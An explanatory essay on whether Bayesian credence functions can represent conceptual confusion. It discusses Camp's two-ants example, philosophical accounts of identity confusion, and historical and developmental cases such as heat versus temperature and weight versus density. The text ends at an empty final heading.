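# Confusion and uncertainty: can a credence function represent being confused?

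## What does a credence function represent?

A credence is a degree of belief. A person with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow expects rain but would not be very surprised by a dry day. A credence function assigns a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) to each proposition on which a person has an opinion. According to Bayesian epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies credences, they ought to obey the axioms of probability at any one time and change in a fixed way as evidence comes in. Frank Ramsey argued for the axioms in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937, and the framework is now a standard picture of rational belief in philosophy and statistics.

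The picture fits someone who knows exactly what she is asking but doesn't know the answer. It is less clear how well it fits people who are confused, such as a scientist whose question turns out to make no sense or a student who uses a word without knowing what it means. Whether a credence function can describe them too depends in particular on two of the model's assumptions.

### Worlds, propositions and numbers

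The model starts from a set of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, although in practice a modeller describes worlds only as finely as the problem needs. Exactly one world in the set is the actual one. A proposition is a set of worlds. For example, "it is raining in Lima" is the set of all worlds in which it is raining in Lima, and believing it means holding that the actual world is in that set. Logical words become operations on sets. "A and B" is the set of worlds in both A and B, "A or B" is the set of worlds in at least one of them, and "not A" is the set of worlds outside A. An algebra of propositions is a collection of these sets that contains "A and B", "A or B" and "not A" whenever it contains A and B.

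A credence function P assigns a number to every proposition in the algebra. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the axioms in their usual form, with Ω standing for the set of all worlds:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every proposition A.
- P(Ω) = 1.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever no world belongs to both A and B.

A and not-A are never true in the same world, and one of them is true in every world, so the credences in them must sum to 1. If B is true in every world where A is true, the credence in B cannot be lower than the credence in A.

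A patient has a blood test for a disease that affects 1 in 100 people like her. The test comes out positive for 90% of those who have the disease and for 5% of those who do not. She either has the disease or doesn't, and her test is either positive or negative, so there are four possible worlds.

| World | Credence before the result |
| --- | --- |
| ill, test positive | 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.0090 |
| ill, test negative | 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0010 |
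| healthy, test positive | 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 |
| healthy, test negative | 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 |

Her credence in a positive result is 0.0090 + 0.0495 = 0.0585. Now the result arrives, and it is positive. The rule for updating, conditionalization, has two steps. The patient sets the credence of the two "test negative" worlds to zero, and then divides what is left by 0.0585 so that the total is 1 again. Her credence that she is ill becomes 0.0090 / 0.0585, or about 0.15. Bayes' theorem packs the same calculation into one line, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

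P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E) = 0.90 × 0.01 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

Suppose her doctor orders a second test. The four worlds don't specify a second result, so each has to be split in two, and the algebra grows from 16 propositions to 256. After another positive result, if the two tests err independently, her credence rises to about 0.77. Conditionalization can calculate this new credence once the eight worlds are in place, but the patient, or whoever is modelling her, has to split the worlds first.

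If propositions are sets of worlds, a logical truth is the set Ω of all worlds, so its credence must be 1. An agent who fits the model is therefore certain of every theorem, however hard the proof, and sees every logical consequence of what she believes. This idealisation is called logical omniscience, and no human meets it. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entailed some facts about Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known for fifty years. He reasonably became more confident of the theory, though he had received no new data, and plain conditionalization cannot represent such a change. This kind of ignorance, called logical uncertainty, seems to differ from confusion, because Einstein already understood both the theory and the orbit and just hadn't done the derivation.

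### Two things the model takes for granted

A credence function assigns numbers to propositions in an algebra, so the algebra has to be specified first. This requires a list of worlds that exclude one another and leave nothing out, and a set of propositions built from them. The probability axioms and Bayes' rule don't determine where the list comes from or whether it divides up the possibilities sensibly.

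The model also assumes that each proposition is either true or false at each world. This assumption is easy to miss because it isn't one of the axioms. It comes from treating a proposition as a set of worlds, since a world either belongs to a set or doesn't. So "A or not A" always gets credence 1.

The main arguments for the axioms also need this assumption. The Dutch book argument shows that someone whose credences break the axioms will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, a person with credence 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is true and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is false. She spends $1.20 and collects exactly $1, because one of the two tickets must win. But if A is neither true nor false, and the bookmaker keeps the money in that case, even a person with credences of 0.5 and 0.5, which obey the axioms, pays $1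 and gets nothing back. A newer defence of the axioms treats a credence as an estimate of a proposition's truth value, counted as 1 or 0, and shows that for any credences that violate the axioms, some alternative is more accurate in every possible case. This accuracy can't be measured when the proposition has no truth value.

### Confusion and its neighbours

Conceptual confusion is a defect in the concepts or questions someone thinks with, rather than a lack of evidence about a clear question. The stock example comes from Camp's *Confusion* (2002). Fred has an ant colony with two big ants, Ant A and Ant B. He takes them to be one ant, which he calls Charley. He has many opinions about Charley, some from looking at Ant A and some from looking at Ant B, but the single ant he thinks he is tracking does not exist.

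A patient waiting for her test result is uncertain rather than confused, because she knows what it would be to have the disease but does not know whether she has it.

A single number can hide the difference between ignorance, in the sense of having next to no information, and knowledge of even odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Keynes in which one urn holds five white balls and five black ones, and another holds ten balls in an unknown mixture of white and black. A credence of 0.5 in drawing white seems right for the first urn. Many would also say 0.5 for the second, because nothing favours either colour. Keynes thought that the two attitudes ought to differ, and some Bayesians accordingly allow the whole interval from 0 to 1 as a credence about the unknown urn. Yet somebody who knows nothing about the second urn still knows what a white ball is and can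 list all eleven possible mixtures, whereas Fred cannot list the possibilities that matter to him.

A person may have an intellectual shortcoming other than ignorance. In *Radical Scepticism and the Epistemology of Confusion*, Carter (2019) starts from Timothy Williamson's view that ignorance is the lack of knowledge, and asks what we should call a lack of understanding if understanding is not a kind of knowledge. If it is not, someone might know a great many facts and still lack understanding.

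Ambiguity is a property of words, and a speaker who knows that "flush" can mean a hand of cards or a reddening of the skin has no problem with either sense. Camp denies that Fred's "Charley" is similarly ambiguous, a name with two bearers that he carelessly mixes up. MacFarlane, in *The Logic of Confusion*, uses file folders to illustrate why that description seems wrong. A person who equivocates has two folders and puts papers in the wrong one, whereas Fred has a single folder whose contents come from two different ants. Asking him which ant he means would not help, since he has only one idea to answer with.

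Camp and MacFarlane have a more basic disagreement about whether confusion is a mental state. Camp holds that it is not, and that to call Fred confused is to take a stand on how others should appraise his reasoning. If so, a credence function, which describes a state of mind, would not represent confusion. MacFarlane is unpersuaded. He points out that dyslexia is not a matter of holding particular beliefs either, yet it is still a fact about how someone's mind works.

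Vagueness is different again because it involves cases that no amount of investigation or conceptual analysis can settle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness. A man 1.8 metres tall, for example, is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and someone who hesitates over whether to call him tall may understand the word perfectly well. A person who is unaware of general relativity has no credence in it, high or low, because the theory is not in her algebra, the set of propositions to which she assigns credences.

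These distinctions are harder to apply in practice. Cole Wyeth's essay *We are confused about agency* (2026) examines the claim in its title, which is common among researchers who study the mathematics of goal-directed systems. Wyeth notes that "confused" goes beyond "uncertain" or "ignorant", since it suggests that people lack even the right concepts to begin with, and gives a probability of about 65% that it is simply the wrong description of what is known about agency. On this view, decision theory, economics and several other fields already supply powerful concepts, and agency may be intricate in the way that life is. A commenter replied that the same could have been said of biology before Darwin. The reply is fair, because biologists of the time also had a large literature, and later ideas showed how much their concepts had been missing. Confusion may be much easier to recognize afterwards,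 or from outside, than while one is confused.

### Confusion as surprise

Writers on Bayesian reasoning often use "confused" to mean something else. In *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls someone in a chatroom saying that a friend with chest pains had called an ambulance, and that the paramedics had told him it was nothing and left. Yudkowsky believed that ambulance crews always took such patients to hospital, and the story felt wrong, but he explained it away by assuming the paramedics knew best. The friend turned out to have made the story up. Yudkowsky concludes that a good reasoner is "more confused by fiction than by reality".

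Credences represent this kind of confusion easily. If a person gave an event E the probability P(E) beforehand, her surprise when it happens is −log₂ P(E), measured in bits. An event with probability 0.25 carries 2 bits of surprise, and one with probability 0.001 carries about 10. Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* derives the logarithm from the requirement that two predictions get the same total score whether one scores them separately or together. If she gives probability 0.6 to a green flash and then 0.25 to a blue one after it, the pair has probability 0.15. The two flashes carry 0.74 and 2 bits of surprise, which add up to the pair's 2.74 bits.

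Low probability alone does not make an outcome confusing. Any exact sequence of twenty fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, which makes 20 bits of surprise, twice that of the one-in-a-thousand event, yet nobody is puzzled by it. As Yudkowsky explains, a tiny probability does not count against a hypothesis unless a rival made the outcome more probable. In the ambulance case there was such a rival, that the story was false, and credence should have moved towards it. But a credence function can express this comparison between rivals too.

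Fred's trouble is different. The people in the chatroom had a clear question, whether the thing had happened, and it had a true answer. Fred might go for months without being surprised. If one day he sees Charley at opposite ends of the colony within a second, his surprise may help him discover his mistake, so surprise can be a symptom of conceptual confusion that was already there.

### Probability and fixed meanings

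We have a general reason to suspect that credences fit the chatroom and not the ant colony. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory from Pascal and Fermat's 1654 letters on dividing the stakes of an interrupted game to its present use as a general logic of scientific inference. It concludes that the theory has an internal limit, because probability concerns the truth of "propositions whose meaning is already fixed", and someone must specify the space of outcomes in advance, if only implicitly. The paper suggests that this limit was hard to see because the early successes came in games of chance and physical measurement, where the concepts could be made precise. But scientists also say that a signal is weak or that a model is acceptable, and asking for the probability that a signal is weak assumes that someone has already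 settled what counts as weak.

This seems right as a description of what the axioms presuppose, but it proves less than it may appear to, for two reasons. First, the examples are all vague terms, and Le Mouël and colleagues propose to handle them with fuzzy logic, in which a thing can belong to a category to a degree. That suits "weak" better than "Charley", where the difficulty is that there are two ants. Second, a Bayesian can reply that the meaning of a word is one more fact about the world. The Bayesian can add some worlds in which "weak" means below 3 units and others in which it means below 5, spread credence over them, and use the formalism as before. This reply works well for someone who is unsure which of several clear meanings is the right one, but Fred has no inkling that there is anything about "Charley" to be unsure of.

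### Three tests

The three tests below are for judging whether any choice of worlds, propositions or numbers can adequately represent a person like Fred. They were devised for this report and do not come from the literature, so a reader can discount any that seem unfair.

*Does the model distinguish a confused agent from an uncertain one?* Suppose Fred has credence 0.5 that Charley has eaten today, and his sister, who knows that there are two ants, has credence 0.5 that Ant A has eaten today. A model in which they differ only in the label on the proposition does not represent Fred's confusion.

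A credence function should predict the agent's inferences and bets. Suppose Fred sees Ant A drink in the morning and Ant B carry a crumb in the afternoon, and concludes that a single ant did both. He would bet money on it. The model should predict that conclusion without attributing to him a logical error he hasn't made. Bets are imperfect evidence of belief, since a person who hates the anxiety of gambling may turn down a bet she is sure to win, but they are often the best evidence available.

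*Does it describe the agent's becoming clear?* When Fred's sister shows him the two ants side by side, he stops asking whether Charley has eaten today and starts asking whether Ant A has and whether Ant B has. Some of his beliefs about Charley become beliefs about Ant A, and some become beliefs about Ant B. He has to give up or recheck others, such as the belief that one ant both drank and carried the crumb. But conditionalization only sets the credences of some worlds to zero and rescales the rest. To pass this test, a model has to give the credences Fred should end up with and show how he gets to them from his earlier ones.

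## Is being confused the same as believing something false?

If Fred's confusion is a false belief, a credence function can represent it easily. Fred gives some false proposition a credence near 1, his sister gives it a credence near 0, and his credence drops when she shows him the two ants. But it is hard to say which proposition this would be.

Frost-Arnold (2011) tells the story more fully in *A new kind of semantics for confusion*. When Fred buys the colony, somebody tells him that it contains one big ant and a lot of small ones. He decides to call the big ant Charley.

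So Fred does believe something false, that his colony has exactly one big ant. But his confusion can't consist in that belief, because a person can have either one without the other. Suppose a neighbour hears the same thing about his own colony, which also has two big ants, but only ever sees one of them. He is wrong about the number of big ants but isn't confused, because his "Charley" is plainly a name for the ant he sees. Another owner has no opinion about how many big ants she has, but assumes that she always sees the same one at the water dish. If two ants take turns at the dish, she is as confused as Fred. A better candidate for what Fred's confusion consists in is a false belief about which ant is which.

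### A false belief about identity

Unnsteinsson (2016), in *Confusion is corruptive belief in false identity*, defends this belief account. He calls it the Frege model, after the logician Gottlob Frege, who discussed how someone might think of Venus as the morning star and as the evening star without realizing they are the same thing. The account covers both combinatory confusion, which is taking two things to be one, and separatory confusion, which is taking one thing to be two. Animals seem to make both mistakes. A dog chases a rabbit behind a rock, a similar rabbit runs out, and the dog carries on as if it were chasing a single rabbit. Another dog, with a bone in its mouth, takes the bone's reflection in a pond for a second bone.

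By Unnsteinsson's definition, a person is confused about identity at a given time if she has an explicit attitude (such as a belief, a hope or a fear) about a and another about b, and one of the following is true:

- a and b are different things, and she believes that a is b, or lacks the belief that they are different (combinatory confusion).
- a and b are the same thing, and she believes that they are different, or lacks the belief that they are the same (separatory confusion).

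The definition is very wide because lacking the relevant belief is enough to meet it. Consider the case of a detective who knows the gardener, is studying a blurred photograph of a man on a roof, and has not decided whether they are the same man. She lacks the belief that they are the same, if they are, or that they are different, if they aren't. Either way the definition counts her as confused, although all she needs is a sharper photograph. Unnsteinsson calls this consequence surprising but accepts that suspending judgement can amount to confusion, because the puzzles behind Frege's theory of meaning arise for people who suspend judgement just as they do for people who are mistaken. That may be a good reason in a theory of names, but the definition is still a poor way to separate confusion from uncertainty, since a credence of 0.5 that the man on the roof is the gardener is ordinary uncertainty.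 The more promising version of the account requires an actual false belief.

The two kinds of confusion may also have less in common than the definition suggests, as Radulescu argues in *Separatory Confusion Does Not Corrupt*. Peter doesn't realize that Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician are the same man. At a political event, he tells the politician that his favourite pianist is Paderewski, whom he would love to meet one day. The remark is clearly about Paderewski, because both of Peter's ideas are of him. In the other kind of confusion, a child whose parent secretly swaps two identical teddy bears every night thinks there is only one bear, which she calls Bill. When she says years later that she really loved Bill, nothing makes her remark about one bear rather than the other.

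Unnsteinsson holds that separatory confusion damages reference too, since Peter intends to refer to Paderewski and also intends not to refer to the man in front of him. Radulescu replies that someone who thinks the Earth is flat also intends not to refer to a sphere, but still refers to the Earth. His reply seems right. Peter has two ideas, so he can ask himself whether the pianist is the politician and get the answer wrong. His mistake can be described quite well as a false belief. Combinatory confusion is harder for the belief account, because there the confused person has only one idea.

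### A concept with two sources

Ruth Millikan locates the fault in Fred's concept. In *On Clear and Confused Ideas*, Millikan (2000) uses "substances" for things that stay the same in useful ways from one meeting to the next, including individual people, materials such as ice, and kinds of animal. She takes a concept of a substance to be an ability to recognize it again, so as to collect knowledge about it and use it. If you find out that Xavier knows Greek, you can rely on this the next time you meet him, but only if you recognize him. Similarly, knowing that yogurt is edible and that the refrigerator contains some won't help a hungry person who fails to connect the two as facts about one food.

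A single mistake doesn't ruin a concept, because people with an ability sometimes fail, just as people who can walk sometimes trip. Millikan mentions that her mother, as a child, once insisted that her own father was "Uncle Albert". Millikan thinks the name did not refer to the father even then, and that the child was misapplying it by her own standards. Fred's case is worse because neither ant is a better candidate than the other for being Charley. His concept is supposed to track one ant, but its information comes from two. Millikan calls such a concept "equivocal". Concepts can also be redundant, as when Peter has two for one man, or empty, when they track nothing real.

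Millikan (1994), in *On Unclear and Indistinct Ideas*, says that misidentifying something is not usually "an innocent act of false judgment", because it muddies the content of the thought itself. If Fred wrongly believes that Charley has eaten today, he can fix this by changing one belief, but if his concept of Charley is faulty, every belief that uses it is affected, even those that fit both ants.

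Confusion also comes in degrees on this view. Millikan (1993), in *Knowing What I'm Thinking Of*, uses "coidentifying" for treating two thoughts as thoughts about the same thing. For example, I see a woman up the block, take her to be my friend Alice, and conclude that Alice is out walking. People can be more or less skilled at coidentifying correctly, so knowing what one is thinking about is a matter of degree. These degrees are not degrees of belief. Fred's concept would be less corrupt if Ant B had supplied only one observation in a hundred, however confident Fred was that he had been watching the same ant.

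### A judgement about Fred's reasoning

Camp also denies that confusion is a false belief, and he doesn't think it is any other kind of mental state either. In a passage that MacFarlane quotes, Camp says that when we say "Fred thinks Ant A is Ant B", we use "thinks" "semantically, not psychologically". On his view, we are announcing that we will assess Fred's arguments about his colony by a specially charitable standard, for which Camp develops a four-valued logic. MacFarlane compares this to giving someone a disabled parking permit rather than describing their disability.

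This is partly right. Suppose a neighbour has only one big ant, also called Charley, and shares all of Fred's opinions. His state of mind may be exactly like Fred's, yet nobody would call him confused. So calling Fred confused is partly a claim about his colony. But whether a belief is false also usually depends on things outside the believer's head, and it doesn't follow that false belief is merely a status we confer on people.

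MacFarlane agrees with Camp that being confused is not the same as believing something false. He uses a comparison with dyslexia to challenge the further inference that, because no belief is at fault, nothing mental is at fault.

MacFarlane also thinks Camp conflates charity towards a reasoner with charity towards her argument. Suppose somebody relies on a form of inference that her education and experience support, though it has a few obscure counterexamples. Her argument is invalid, but she has not reasoned badly. We could be equally charitable to Fred without changing our standard for arguments. MacFarlane agrees that Fred isn't equivocating when he uses "Charley", but for a psychological reason, which is that Fred takes all his uses of the word to be uses of a single name. I find this persuasive. People who understand Fred's situation treat him leniently because of how his mind is organized,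 and a model of belief could in principle describe that.

### Can Fred think that the two ants are one?

Camp and Millikan both argue that a person in Fred's position cannot have the false belief that the belief account attributes to him. Unnsteinsson calls this the objection from unavailable representation. Millikan's example is a person who has often met each of two identical twins, Bill and Biff, and thinks they are one man. Applied to Fred, the argument goes like this:

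1. To believe that Ant A is Ant B, Fred needs a thought of Ant A and a separate thought of Ant B.
2. The only idea he has of either ant is his idea of Charley.
3. If "Charley" refers only to Ant A, Fred has no thought of Ant B. The closest he can get is the belief that Charley is Charley, which is trivial.
4. If it refers only to Ant B, he has no thought of Ant A, and the same thing happens.
5. If it refers to both ants together, as one scattered object, he still has only one idea, and the belief needs two.
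6. So Fred does not believe that Ant A is Ant B.

In any case, it would be strange for "Charley" to refer to both ants together because, as Frost-Arnold observes, "Charley has 12 legs and two heads" would then be true.

Step 2 is the easiest to doubt. While Fred watches Ant B carry a crumb, he can think "this is the ant I saw drinking this morning". "This" refers to Ant B, and his memory is of Ant A, so he has an explicit, false belief about identity. Unnsteinsson uses thoughts like these. He also suggests that a confused name might be ambiguous without its user's knowledge, referring sometimes to one twin and sometimes to the other. If I confuse Bill with Biff but point straight at Bill when I say "Bill is right there", I seem to be talking about Bill.

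However, Fred can be confused without such thoughts. A month later, he may have forgotten every particular sighting and remember only that Charley is strong and drinks a lot. He can then no longer think of each ant separately, as "this" or as the one he remembers glimpsing, but he is still confused. His earlier beliefs of the form "this is that" look more like effects of his confusion than the confusion itself.

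Unnsteinsson's main reply works even if Fred has no such thoughts. It depends on distinguishing the confused person's language from that of the theorist who describes him. Fred has one name, "Charley", where the theorist has two, "Ant A" and "Ant B", which Fred would probably start using if he learned the truth. The theorist can mention Fred's name in quotation marks but can't use it herself without becoming confused too. She therefore explains his behaviour in her own language, saying that he believes Ant A is Ant B. Fred can have this belief even if he can't express it to himself.

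This makes it an unusual kind of implicit belief. Someone who believes there are eight planets also implicitly believes there are fewer than fifty, and she could work this out at once. Fred could not work out from his other beliefs that Ant A is Ant B. Unnsteinsson compares beliefs like Fred's to a bias, which can guide a person's thinking without being a conscious thought. We often explain behaviour by attributing beliefs that people haven't put into words. If Bella confuses the twins and greets Biff with "Hi Bill", we say she thinks the man in front of her is Bill. The reply also allows dogs and infants to be confused without having any concept of identity.

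The reply answers the objection as stated, since steps 1 to 6 rule out only a belief that Fred can represent to himself. But the case for attributing the implicit belief to him depends on that belief being able to explain how he reasons.

### A regress of identity beliefs

Goodman (2024), in *Confusion and Explanation*, argues that it cannot. She is willing to grant that people have "strongly implicit" beliefs, which they may be unable to represent at all. Her objection uses John Campbell's 1987 argument about the novelist George Eliot, whose real name was Mary Ann Evans. In each row of the table, the conclusion is supposed to be that the author of *Middlemarch* was born in Nuneaton.

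| Premises | Is the argument valid? |
| --- | --- |
| George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*. George Eliot was born in Nuneaton. | Yes |
| George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*. Mary Ann Evans was born in Nuneaton. | No |
| George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*. Mary Ann Evans was born in Nuneaton. George Eliot is Mary Ann Evans. | Yes |
| George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*. Mary Ann Evans was born in Nuneaton. George Eliot is George Eliot. | No |

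The referential content of a premise consists of the people, things and properties it is about, regardless of how we think of them. "George Eliot is Mary Ann Evans" and "George Eliot is George Eliot" have the same referential content, since both are about one woman being identical to herself. Only the first makes the argument valid, so referential content can't explain its validity. Adding another identity premise doesn't help, because the same question arises about that premise. Something else has to show that the premises are about the same person. In the top row, the repeated name does this.

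Goodman applies the same reasoning to beliefs. If an implicit identity belief has only referential content, it can't explain why a person combines two of her other beliefs. If it also has some feature that links it to those beliefs, then presumably they could have such a feature themselves, which would make the identity belief unnecessary. On the concept account, beliefs can be linked simply by using the same concept, and Goodman thinks this gives it the advantage.

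Her examples are about two names for one person, whereas Fred has one name for two ants. "Ant A is Ant B" is false, so it doesn't have the same referential content as "Ant A is Ant A". But a similar problem seems to arise. Fred concludes that one ant both drank and carried a crumb. The belief that Ant A is Ant B can lead him to this conclusion only if his mind already treats the Ant A in that belief as the ant that drank. If this requires another belief, his mind must link that belief to the others too. On the concept account, Fred needs only his beliefs that Charley drank and that Charley carried a crumb.

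Unnsteinsson (2024), in *Inference and identity*, replies that an identity belief need not be a premise. People who infer Q from "P" and "if P then Q" don't need a further premise saying that this is allowed, because their minds already work according to the rule. An implicit belief that a is b could work the same way, as part of the mind's architecture, so no regress would begin. But a rule that is written down looks like another line of the argument, and we can always ask for one more. Unnsteinsson adds that beliefs with the same referential content can differ in structure. "a is b" has two different constituents and "a is a" has one that occurs twice, so different rules of inference can apply to them.

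He also argues that the concept account leaves out something essential, the person's belief about identity. He coins the word "fregentity" for a relation that includes every connection between a and b except identity itself, such as being in the same mental file. If a is F and b is G, it follows that something is both F and G if a is b, but not if they are merely fregentical. Changing what a person believes about identity also changes whether her inference is good, which suggests that the belief is part of the explanation.

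I think Unnsteinsson's first point stops the regress. The point about fregentity is less convincing in Fred's case. Only identity would make Fred's conclusion follow, but the ants are not identical, and he draws it anyway. To explain why, we need to know what his mind does with the two sightings, and filing them together under "Charley" seems to be enough.

Treating the belief as a rule also brings the two accounts much closer together. A built-in rule for treating information about either ant as information about one ant is hard to distinguish from a single concept for both. Unnsteinsson maintains that the belief is more basic, because a concept is designed to track both x and y only if x is y. Goodman would presumably reply that the concept alone explains the inference. Either way, Fred makes the inference because of how his mind is organized, and he has no separate thought that he could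 examine and reject.

### What Fred can have a credence in

If the objection from unavailable representation holds, "Ant A is Ant B" is not in Fred's algebra, so he gives it no credence at all, not even 0. His confusion then can't consist in having some credence in it.

He has credences about Charley. He might have credence 0.9 that Charley drank today and 0.8 that Charley carried a crumb. If he treats these as independent, his credence that Charley did both is 0.72. These numbers obey the probability axioms. The neighbour who has just one big ant could have the same credences, so we can't tell from them which of the two men is confused.

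The implicit belief doesn't help much here, even if Unnsteinsson is right about it. We could truly say, in our own language, that Fred believes Ant A is Ant B. But if the belief is a rule that Fred's mind follows, he can't be 70% confident of it or decide what odds to accept on it, because he can't formulate the proposition. We also can't add the proposition to his algebra for him. In no possible world are two different ants one ant, so in the standard model "Ant A is Ant B" is the empty set of worlds and must have credence 0, when we wanted a credence near 1.

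Millikan goes further and denies that there are any judgements of identity. In her view, to accept that a is b is to merge one's concepts of a and b, and the function of an identity statement is to cause this merging. Papineau and Shea (2002), in *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas*, object that people can doubt identities they have long accepted. For example, someone who has believed for years that Cary Grant is Archie Leach might glimpse a paragraph in a magazine and wonder whether Leach is really Clark Gable. If accepting the identity merged his ideas of Grant and Leach, he no longer has the separate idea of Leach that he needs to wonder this.

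Papineau and Shea consider the solution that people rarely believe an identity fully. They point out that full belief is abnormal from a Bayesian point of view, and even irrational, because it rules out second thoughts. Someone with credence 0.98 that Grant is Leach could keep the two ideas separate while treating them as one for most purposes. An ordinary credence function can represent at least this person's uncertainty. But the description fits people who started with two ideas, whereas Fred has had only one from the beginning.

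Fred can still be uncertain about how many big ants are in his colony. He might give a credence of 0.01 to there being two, and raise it if Charley seemed to cross the colony impossibly fast. He understands the proposition that there are two. Yet even if his credence in it rose to 0.99, his other credences would still be about Charley, and he would not yet have any about Ant A or Ant B.

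## What do conflated concepts in science and childhood look like?

Fred mistakes two ants for one and uses a single name for both. People can make the same mistake with a general concept such as heat or speed. Psychologists call a concept undifferentiated if it combines what later become two separate concepts. We can learn more about how such people behave from real cases than from Fred, because some were scientists who published their experiments and others are children whom psychologists can test.

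### Heat and temperature

If you pour a cup of water at 80°F into a cup at 100°F, you get two cups at 90°F. The heat in the two cups adds up, but their temperatures don't. Heat and temperature can also rank things in opposite orders. A quarter of a litre of water at 90°C is hotter than ten litres at 30°C. But as they cool to freezing point, the quarter litre gives off enough heat to melt about 0.28 kg of ice, and the ten litres enough to melt about 3.75 kg.

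Two of Galileo's pupils founded the Accademia del Cimento in Florence in 1657. Its members used sealed glass thermometers filled with alcohol. The scale had 100 parts and ran from the level for snow to the level for summer heat, according to NLK's *Saggi di naturali esperienze fatte nell’Accademia del cimento*, a museum page about the Academy's records. The psychologists Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey published a study of the Academy's concept of heat in 1983, and *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (Carey, 1988) summarizes their findings.

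The Florentines worked with a single quantity, "degree of heat", and related it to mechanical effects such as expansion. A modern reader can see from the context that the phrase sometimes refers to temperature and sometimes to amount of heat. The Florentines did not measure the two separately or ask how one depends on the other, so they couldn't pose the questions Joseph Black asked in the following century, such as how much heat it takes to melt snow or warm a pound of water by one degree.

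More thermometer readings or a finer scale would only have given them more exact values for "degree of heat", without showing them the difference. Suppose a member of the Academy had tried the small and large amounts of water on ice. The small amount would have read higher on the thermometer, but the large amount would have melted more ice. With a single idea of heat, he would have had two conflicting measures of the same thing, and he could have blamed the ice or the thermometer. He needed to keep the reading fixed, vary the amount of water, and record the effect on the ice as a second quantity. It is hard to see why anyone would plan that experiment without already suspecting that there were two quantities.

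Carey considers a rival explanation, that people before Black had both concepts and wrongly believed that heat and temperature always rise together. That would be an ordinary false belief. Someone who held it would give a credence close to 0 to the possibility that ice takes in heat without getting warmer, and would raise it when she saw melting ice do that. Someone with only one concept has no such possibility in her algebra. These two people could write the same sentences for years, so Wiser and Carey looked at how the Florentines used the concept in their theory. They found no separate laws for the two quantities and no attempt to relate them. This is partly an argument from silence, but the Florentines studied heat systematically, so the absence is some evidence that they had only one concept.

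### Weight and density

Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, tested whether 78 children aged 3 to 9 distinguish an object being heavy from it being heavy for its size. They didn't expect any of the children to calculate a density.

The children could tell size from weight. They predicted which cubes would fit in a box, with only 11 errors in 624 answers, and which would collapse a foam bridge and squash the toy alligator underneath. They made more mistakes about the bridge. If they had been mixing up size and weight, these mistakes would have been more common for cubes that were big and light or small and heavy, but they were not.

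Telling steel from aluminium was harder. The experimenters first let the children handle pairs of pieces of the same size, in which the steel one was always heavier. They then covered ten new blocks in yellow paper and asked each child to sort them into a steel family and an aluminium family. The two smallest steel blocks weighed 72 and 148 grams, and the two largest aluminium blocks weighed 263 and 300 grams, so a child who sorted by weight alone would get some wrong. The last column of the table combines this task with two others about the same distinction.

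| Age | Sorted by weight alone | Mixed weight and density | Sorted by density | Conflated the two across all three tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 61% | 6% | 11% | 9 of 18 |
| 4 | 61% | 33% | 0% | 9 of 18 |
| 5 | 28% | 50% | 22% | 15 of 18 |
| 6–7 | 0% | 58% | 42% | 9 of 12 |
| 8–9 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 4 of 12 |

The remaining three- and four-year-olds followed no clear pattern. A child who mixed the two might put the 72-gram steel block with the steel and the 148-gram one with the aluminium, a sorting that no single weight cut-off could produce. When the experimenters gave the children the same awkward blocks two at a time and asked which was steel, they judged by weight almost twice as often.

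Density also affected some judgements of weight. Eleven children showed signs of this when they judged which of two cylinders was heavier, and eight of them had also conflated weight and density in the density tasks.

Smith and colleagues treat a child's mistakes as signs of a single, conflated concept of weight and density only if she uses both ideas, mixes them unsystematically, and never applies either one consistently by itself or connects it separately with her other ideas. Half of the three- and four-year-olds showed no trace of the idea of being heavy for one's size, so they had nothing to conflate with weight. Conflation was most common at five. It is in one sense a step forward, because a child has to learn something about density before she can confuse it with weight.

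### Kuhn on speed

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, asked what is wrong with such concepts in his essay *A Function for Thought Experiments* (1964). One of his examples comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who showed children two moving toy cars and asked which was faster. Many chose the car that reached the goal first, even if it had also started first. But if the other car visibly rushed to catch up, they might call that one faster. The two standards usually agree in everyday life, so the children had little reason to notice that they were using both.

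Kuhn finds a similar concept in Aristotle, who called one body quicker than another if it covers the same distance in less time. This compares whole journeys. But Aristotle also thought falling bodies speed up, which is a claim about speed at a moment. Galileo brought the two ideas into conflict by imagining one body falling straight down and another sliding down a ramp of the same height. Suppose the height is 5 metres, the ramp is 10 metres long and frictionless, and gravity accelerates a falling body at 10 metres per second every second.

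| Stretch | Length | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical drop | 5 m | 1.00 s |
| Top half of the ramp | 5 m | 1.41 s |
| Bottom half of the ramp | 5 m | 0.59 s |

The falling body is faster than the sliding one if we look at the top half of the ramp, and slower if we look at the bottom half. Both bodies reach the ground at 10 metres per second, so they are equally fast when they land. A person with Aristotle's concept could accept all these figures and still not know which body is faster. She needs to distinguish average speed from speed at an instant, as Galileo did, rather than take another measurement.

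Kuhn thinks Aristotle's concept of speed is not self-contradictory, unlike the concept of a square circle. No possible world contains a square circle, but Aristotle's concept would work perfectly in a world where everything moved at a constant speed, because average speed and speed at an instant would always agree. It fails in our world because things change speed. Smith and colleagues take the same view of children's concepts and credit it to Kuhn. They hold that an undifferentiated concept is not confused in itself, but that applying it to the world can lead to confusion.

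This seems right about the concept, but it is too kind to Aristotle. He knew that falling bodies speed up, so the conflict followed from things he already accepted. It is also a problem for the standard model of credence. Someone who considers only worlds with constant speeds can have credences that obey every axiom. But the actual world is not among the worlds she considers, and conditionalization can't add it.

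### How to recognize a conflation

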